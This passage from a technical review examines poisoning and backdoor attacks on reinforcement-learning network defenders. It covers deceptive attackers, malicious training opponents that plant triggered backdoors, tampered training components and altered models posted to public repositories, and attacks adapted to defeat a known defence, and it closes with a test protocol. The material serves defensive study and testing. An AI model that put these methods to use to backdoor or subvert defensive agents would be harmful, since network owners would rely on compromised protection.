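The result is hard to quantify because the researchers present it as curves and phrases such as "most of the time". They don't say how many ordinary-looking actions the attacker took or how the damage grew as it took more, and they tested deception against only one of the three algorithms. They also kept the defender's settings from the first experiment. A defender tuned for the deceptive attacker might have done better, since the PPO result shows how much the learning rate can matter even without deception.

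It's also unclear whether the deception corrupted the defender's learning or only made the task harder. If a compromised machine behaves much like a clean one, even the best defender will make more mistakes. To separate the two effects, researchers could take the defender trained against the deceptive attacker and test it against the original one. If it failed there too, it would have learned something wrong. They could also compare it with the best defence they can find against the deceptive attacker.

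The experiment probably ran in simulation. Training took about 120,000 episodes, and a game on an emulated network of ten machines averaged ten minutes, so playing that many games one after another would take more than two years. The ordinary-looking actions were therefore probably simulated events rather than real programs whose traffic a detection system had to interpret.

The experiment shows that a defender that succeeds against one attacker can fail when that attacker disguises its behaviour, even if nobody alters the records. Molina-Markham and colleagues describe the deception as simple, so a more carefully designed version might do more harm. They use the result to argue that researchers should train and test defenders across many different network environments.

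Indirect manipulation can also affect systems whose designers assume trusted measurements and leave training-time poisoning out of scope. Jamshidi and colleagues do both in their 2026 defence for SDNs, but they acknowledge that hostile traffic can still skew the summary statistics that guide their language models. They tested traffic that imitated legitimate bursts, such as many devices updating their software at once. The attacker in that test was trying to disrupt the network and avoid detection, rather than to teach the agents a bad policy.

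### Practice opponents from outside

An attacker can also influence the defender before it is deployed. Developers often train agents against opponents that someone else built, and network defenders commonly train against attackers that come with a simulator. Liu and colleagues asked whether a malicious opponent could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

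Their malicious opponent needs no access to the victim's observations, rewards or model. It only makes legal moves in the game, chosen so that the victim earns reward for the behaviour the attacker wants. Someone who knows the trigger can later play against the trained agent and set off that behaviour. The malicious simulator that Rathbun and colleagues studied needs more control, because it replaces some of the victim's actions.

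Liu and colleagues report that poisoning 3 per cent of training experiences could activate over 90 per cent of triggered actions and cut the victim's average return by 80 per cent. The version of *Fox in the Henhouse* presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) describes that success rate as a peak, and only one of the twelve main combinations of game, algorithm and neural network exceeded 90 per cent. The table shows four of these combinations, with the victim's return when the opponent spent none or 30 per cent of its time on the trigger.

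| Game | Victim | Triggers that worked | Return, no triggers | Return, 30% triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | PPO, long memory | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Boxing | PPO, recent frames only | 35.0% | 87.6 | 57.1 |
| Surround | DQN, long memory | 84.4% | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| Pong | DQN, recent frames only | 31.4% | 13.0 | 8.6 |

The 3 per cent figure may also understate the poisoning, because it is the probability that the opponent starts a trigger, and each trigger lasts four steps. If that probability applies at every ordinary step, triggers would take up about a tenth of the training steps.

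In Boxing, two older attacks that had direct access to the victim's training activated 99.1 and 93.6 per cent of their triggers, so direct access gave the attacker only a small advantage. Retraining the victim against normal opponents did not remove the backdoor. In one test, 128,000 more training steps only reduced the share of triggers that worked from 83.2 to 69.5 per cent.

A network defender might be harder to attack this way. Agents with longer memories were more vulnerable, as were those playing games in which success depends on the opponent's moves. The SDN defender has to respond to its opponent, but it sees only the current state and has no memory of earlier steps, so it couldn't recognise the trigger used in these games, which was four steps of doing nothing. An attacker would need a trigger visible in a single set of readings.

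### Backdoors in training software and finished models

Training software offers another route. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) studied two backdoors that an attacker could introduce through shared code or models. Their paper, *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026.

The first is in a software component that stores experiences during training. The attacker has to get the owner to use a malicious version of this component, but needs no other access to the owner's code. Authenticating the logs would not help, because the component can alter the data after the owner's system has checked it. The owner would have to verify the software. Vyas and colleagues point to a precedent in which a malicious package took the place of a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

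The attacker plants the second backdoor by altering the parameters of a finished model, then uploads the model to a public repository. This is not training-time poisoning, because the attacker doesn't need training data or access to the training process. An owner who downloads a trained defender and freezes it to avoid poisoning could still be exposed to this backdoor.

Vyas and colleagues tested both backdoors on six Atari games but not on networks. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the games.

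| Measure | Malicious component | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers that produced the attacker's chosen action | 23–100% | 99–100% |
| Loss of return when the trigger appeared | 41–100% | 73–100% |
| Normal performance kept without the trigger | 76–100% | 85–100% |

The altered model also withstood two defences designed to remove backdoors. In Breakout, one defence restored an agent with an older backdoor to an average score of 330, but the agent with the new backdoor scored only 5.

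Vyas and colleagues say that the backdoor planted by the malicious component survives full retraining, but this holds only if the owner reuses the component, which then alters the new model's training data too. Replacing the component with a clean copy and training from scratch should remove the backdoor, but the owner would first have to suspect the component.

The trigger for the malicious component was a white patch in the corner of the screen, where it had no effect on the game. The SDN defender's input has no unused space, because every bit describes a machine or a link. An attacker would have to use a pattern of compromised machines and broken links as the trigger, then either create that pattern in the real network or falsify the readings to show it.

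## How should defences against poisoning be tested?

A good test shows whether a defender still learns to protect its network while an attacker corrupts its training, even when the attacker knows about the defence. Han and colleagues tested their defences against a few attacks on two networks, but not against an attacker who knew about the defences. Most recent research on testing network defenders shows how to design a stronger test, although it doesn't deal with poisoning.

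### Preserved nodes, lost servers and training loss

Han and colleagues sorted the runs of each state attack by whether the attack had no effect, caused the defender to preserve fewer nodes, or let the attacker take the critical server. They also reported the average number of preserved nodes. A tester needs both measures. A defender that cuts off every neighbour of the critical server will never lose the server, but will make it unusable. The average can be the same for a defender that always loses a few machines and one that usually loses none but occasionally loses the server.

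For reward flipping, they also plotted the training loss, which rose even though the defender eventually learned the same policy. A low loss can also mislead, because loss measures how well the defender predicts its targets, and under attack those targets come from corrupted records. In the toy network with the printer, a compromised file server that reported itself as clean raised the reward for waiting from 0.5 to 0.75. If that happened every time, the defender would learn to expect 0.75 and, ignoring later rewards, its loss would fall to zero even though the reward was false.

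The defender's own reward is a poor score for the same reason. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, instead calculate a score from the simulator's true state. At each step *t* they count the compromised machines both during the step and at its end, and take the larger number:

$$\text{Score}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{during}},\ m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

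Counting compromised machines during the step matters because the attacker and defender take turns in most simulators. If the defender moves second, it can clean a machine before the simulator records the state, so the compromise never affects the reward.

Bates and colleagues used the score to compare defenders trained with different rewards. For each setting, they trained 25 defenders and tested each for 1,000 episodes. In Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator, one group received +1 when no machine was compromised, −1 when all were, and nothing otherwise. These defenders averaged 2.0 compromised machines, compared with 6.2 for defenders trained on a detailed reward that penalised each compromised machine and costly actions.

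The results were less clear in MiniCAGE, a fast version of the second CAGE Challenge. The table compares the contest's standard reward with a simple one that gives +1 only while the attacker remains confined to its starting area.

| Measure (lower is better) | Simple reward | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average compromised machines | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Average in the worst 5 per cent of cases | 3.11 | 2.02 |
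| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Bates and colleagues prefer the simple reward, partly because it confined most of the attacker's high-level access to ordinary users' machines, where it does the least harm. But an owner who cares most about the critical server could reasonably choose the standard reward. Reporting only the average when testing a poisoning defence would hide this choice.

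### How much can 20 runs show?

Han and colleagues repeated each set of their 2018 experiments 15 to 25 times. If the attacker took the critical server in 6 of 20 runs, the observed rate would be 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, would run from about 15 to 52 per cent. If this happened in 30 of 100 runs, the interval would narrow to about 22 to 40 per cent.

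Han and colleagues don't give the number of runs in their follow-up study, where the inversion defence cut the share of lost servers from almost 100 per cent to less than 30. If there were only 20 runs with the defence and 20 without it, chance would still be an implausible explanation for so large a drop, but the defence's true failure rate could be anywhere from about one in seven to one in two.

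Smaller differences are much harder to establish. If one attack took the server in 12 of 20 runs and another in 8 of 20, a gap at least that large would occur about 34 per cent of the time even if the attacks were equally strong. The finding that black-box attacks are only slightly weaker than white-box ones is therefore imprecise. The ten-game comparisons by Borchjes and colleagues provide even weaker evidence.

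Even a defence that never lost the server in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, a tester would need about 60 runs without a loss.

For poisoning, each of these runs should be a separate training run, because the attack does its damage during training. A thousand test episodes with one poisoned defender measure that defender precisely, but the next one trained in the same way may turn out very differently. Bates and colleagues found large differences between runs even without poisoning. In their hardest setting, 25 defenders trained with the same reward averaged 18 compromised machines, but the best averaged 0.94.

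In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) review 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. They recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Fifty-eight per cent of the papers didn't discuss multiple runs, so Han and colleagues did better than most.

The review also found that 71 per cent of the papers did not fully show that training had settled before it stopped. In the reviewers' own experiment in MiniCAGE, two of four settings were still improving after 2.5 million steps. Because reward flipping delays learning, a tester who stops training early could mistake a slow learner for a failed one. Training for longer but reporting only the final policy would hide the delay. Testers should therefore publish the whole learning curve.

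### An attacker who knows the defence

An owner has to assume that attackers will eventually find out how a defence works, for example from a published paper or stolen software. A defence may stop an existing attack only because nobody designed the attack with that defence in mind.

This happened repeatedly with image classifiers. According to Han and colleagues, researchers proposed many defences against altered images but mostly tested them on weak attacks, or on attackers who didn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner then defeated ten methods of detecting altered images. Warren He and co-authors defeated a defence that simplifies each image, along with combinations of several weak defences. Athalye and co-authors got around defences that work by obscuring the gradients attackers use.

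An adaptive attack on the inversion defence would be simple to design. The original attacker looks for false readings δ that lower the Q-value of the best action *a'*. An adaptive attacker would run the defence on each candidate and judge the result after the correction:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ Q\big(s' + \delta + D(s' + \delta),\ a'\big)$$

Here *D* is the defence's correction. In the toy network, this attacker would find that the defence reverses the pair of false readings that hides laptop 1 and flags the printer, but not the pair that hides the file server and flags laptop 2.

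The extra computation would be modest. In the strongest attack on the 100-node network, the attacker chose two of eight nodes to flag and had two to hide, which gives at most 28 combinations. The defence evaluates 100 altered states for each combination, so an attacker with a copy of the defender would need about 2,800 evaluations per experience.

An attacker could also easily plan around the defence that raises rewards by 5 per cent, by choosing readings that put a wrong action too far ahead for the increase to offset.

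Han and colleagues didn't test either defence this way. In 2018 they listed attacks by an adversary who knows the defence as future work. Their follow-up repeats the warning from image classification, but the attacker in its main tests ignores the inversion defence. They came closest to such a test with the calculated attack that poisoned the compressed state from the start.

### A trained attacker against finished defenders

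Recent work on cyber-defence agents shows how much test results can depend on the attacker. In August 2026, Masukawa and colleagues tested their attacker, Trident, on four defenders for CAGE 4, a later contest in which several agents defend one network. They trained Trident separately for each defender. The table shows each defender's average return, where values closer to zero are better.

| Defender | Against the standard script | Against Trident | Loss |
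|---|---|---|---|
| GNN (represents the network as a graph) | −202 | −2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL 3 (divides defence into sub-tasks) | −133 | −850 | 541% |
| H-MARL 4 (another version of the same design) | −941 | −2,242 | 138% |
| MARL (each agent learns from its own view) | −171 | −1,717 | 903% |

The four losses average 628 per cent. Each is the fall in return divided by the size of the defender's original return. A loss can exceed 100 per cent because the returns are negative and can keep falling.

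These percentages depend heavily on each defender's starting return, so the returns themselves are more informative than the average percentage. H-MARL 4 has the smallest percentage loss, but it lost about 1,300 points, compared with about 720 for H-MARL 3. Adding up the four returns before calculating the percentage gives a loss of 376 per cent instead of 628. The damage is severe by either calculation, and much larger than the variation between the three runs.

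Masukawa and colleagues also trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker against each defender. These attackers did only 36 per cent damage on average, and H-MARL 4 did better against its attacker than against the standard script. In CyberWheel, another simulator, the ordinary attacker did slightly more damage than Trident. A tester who uses only one kind of trained attacker could therefore badly overestimate a defender's strength.

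The defenders had finished learning before these attacks, so Trident tests trained agents rather than poisoned training. A similar search for the best poisoning strategy would take far more computation, because a tester has to train a defender under each strategy to measure its full effect. Trident can score an attack after one episode of 500 steps. If training takes 2.5 million steps, as it did for the defenders in MiniCAGE, one trial uses as many steps as 5,000 Trident episodes. Choosing each false reading with the defence in mind takes less computation, and the tester could reserve full training runs for the most promising strategies.

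### Is the simulated network a fair test?

McFadden and colleagues identified 11 common pitfalls. Every paper they reviewed had at least two, and the average was 5.8. Two reviewers judged each paper separately and initially agreed on 81.5 per cent of the ratings. The review excluded research on attacking learning agents, but several of the pitfalls also apply to the SDN experiments.

| Pitfall | Papers affected, at least in part | In the SDN experiments |
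|---|---|---|
| Ignoring hidden information | 61% | The detector misses some compromised nodes, but the defender has no memory of earlier readings |
| Ignoring change over time | 55% | The attacker follows a script from fixed starting points |
| An oversimplified environment | 41% | Each node has two states, and there is no background traffic |
| Assumptions that fail in practice | 29% | The detector never raises a false alarm until the attacker tampers with it |

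McFadden and colleagues measured the effects of two such simplifications in MiniCAGE. Defenders that had always moved before the attacker in training scored −17.2 under the same conditions, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Defenders trained only against B_line scored −19.0 against it and −104.1 against Meander. Against a mixture of the two attackers, defenders trained against both scored −60.2 and those trained only against B_line scored −61.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

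*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from a workshop of 25 specialists. It recommends attackers that vary and adapt, realistic activity by ordinary users, and checks of the simulator against real software. It also suggests recording which machines the attacker reaches and where the defender acts, since a defender with a bad strategy can still earn a good average reward. This is expert advice rather than experimental evidence, but much of it agrees with the measurements in MiniCAGE.

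The workshop participants also warned against "magic" observations, which give the defender information that no monitoring tool could reliably provide. One of their examples is a state that lists whether each machine is compromised. The SDN defender's state does this, although its simulated detector misses one compromised node in ten. A poisoning test built on such a state skips a difficult part of the attack, because a real attacker would have to produce false logs or alerts that cause the monitoring system to report the wrong state.

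Simulators can also contain errors. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) documented faults in the widely used simulator for the second CAGE Challenge. Some of the defender's actions worked incorrectly; for example, the simulator treated a decoy for one service as a decoy for another. Only certain kinds of break-in reliably affected the reward. The defender's observations also sometimes missed break-ins, and the detection rate was much lower on some machines.

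Such a fault could distort a poisoning experiment. If the simulator already hides break-ins on one machine, the clean baseline contains false negatives that nobody planted. The attacker's false negatives on that machine would then have little extra effect, and the defence could look better than it is.

Emerson and colleagues repaired the simulator and built MiniCAGE, which ran up to about 950 times as fast as the original in their tests. When they ran six pairs of scripted attackers and defenders in both, the scores matched almost perfectly. But a learning agent might still find and exploit a difference between the two simulators that the scripted agents don't trigger. The studies by McFadden, Bates, Hicks and Emerson share several authors at the Alan Turing Institute in London, so their agreement is not fully independent.

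### Why one network is not enough

More runs on the 32-node network would not have revealed that raising rewards by 5 per cent works poorly on the 100-node one.

In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) tested six defenders that they had entered in the second CAGE Challenge on slightly changed networks. Swapping two servers and their operating systems, while keeping the network's overall structure, lowered the score of their sixth-placed defender from −59 to −184. When they swapped four users' machines and changed some of the attacker's routes, their tenth-placed defender beat their second-placed one by −95 to −166. Adding routes without changing any machines did less harm.

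Much of the damage came from how these defenders' input encodes the network. Each bit refers to a particular machine, so the defenders learn facts about that machine that stop being true after a swap. The SDN defender's state uses the same kind of encoding.

Wolk and colleagues also changed Meander so that it could attack machines it already controlled, which wasted some of its turns. Three simple defenders that didn't learn scored better against this version, but five of the six learned defenders scored 11 to 65 per cent worse. An attacker can therefore expose a weakness in learned defenders just by being unfamiliar to them.

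Molina-Markham and colleagues propose replacing the single test network with a probability distribution over networks. They define the distribution with a generative program, which makes random choices each time it runs. For example, it might create 20 to 200 machines, connect them, place the critical server, and select the attacker's starting points and tactics. Researchers can fit some of the probabilities of these choices to real logs. The range of networks and attackers must have limits, because no defender could learn to handle every conceivable one.

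For a poisoning defence, the tester would train a new defender on each network *e* drawn from the distribution *D* while the attacker tampers with its training. The defence's score is then the average result of these defenders, written π<sub>e</sub>:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim D}\left[\text{score}(\pi_e, e)\right]$$

The tester should also report the kinds of network on which the defence fails, since the defence's owner has only one network to protect. Molina-Markham and colleagues propose this method but have not tested it. Their evidence that deception degrades a defender comes from a single ten-machine network.

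### A test protocol

These sources suggest a test in which the researchers train defenders under six conditions on each network.

| Defence | Attack | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The clean baseline |
| None | Standard | The damage without protection |
| Tested defence | None | The harm the defence does by itself |
| Tested defence | Standard | Protection against a known attack |
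| Tested defence | Adaptive | Protection against an attacker who knows the defence |
| Random corrections | Standard | Whether the defence's choice of corrections matters |

The last condition suits the inversion defence. Other defences would need a different control, such as random changes to rewards.

1. Set the attack budget in advance. It should specify which readings and rewards the attacker can change, how many at a time, during which steps, and what the attacker knows. Compare attacks only at equal budgets, and test several budgets, starting with one that a single compromised machine would allow.

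2. Establish the clean baseline. Tune the defended and undefended learners equally, train both until their results settle, and publish the learning curves. Include a simple rule that doesn't learn, to check that the task needs a learning defender at all.

3. Give the adaptive attacker the defence's full design and enough computation to run it. Try more than one method of finding attacks.

4. Draw at least 20 fresh networks that the designers did not use to develop the defence. Vary the intruder's tactics and starting points, and randomise whether the intruder or the defender moves first.

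5. Train five defenders per network under each condition. This makes 100 runs per condition and 600 in total for each budget and learning algorithm. Use the same networks and random seeds throughout. Runs on the same network will tend to resemble one another, so calculate the confidence intervals from the variation between networks.

6. Score every defender on the simulator's true state, once with accurate readings and once with the false readings continuing. Report how often the attacker takes the critical server, the average number of preserved nodes, and the average of the worst 5 per cent of runs. With 100 runs, that last figure rests on only five defenders, so it will be rough.

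7. Record the cost of the defence in computing time, extra training steps and healthy machines isolated. The test itself is also expensive. Bates and colleagues used about 1,478 processor-days for their experiments, including preliminary work and repeats, so researchers with less computing power may have to use smaller networks or a faster simulator.

8. Weigh the protection under attack against the performance with no attack. Suppose a defence saves ten nodes on average when an attacker poisons the training and loses one when nobody does. By that measure alone, it is worth using if the owner puts the chance of poisoning above one in eleven. If the defence saves only two nodes against an adaptive attacker, the threshold rises to one in three.
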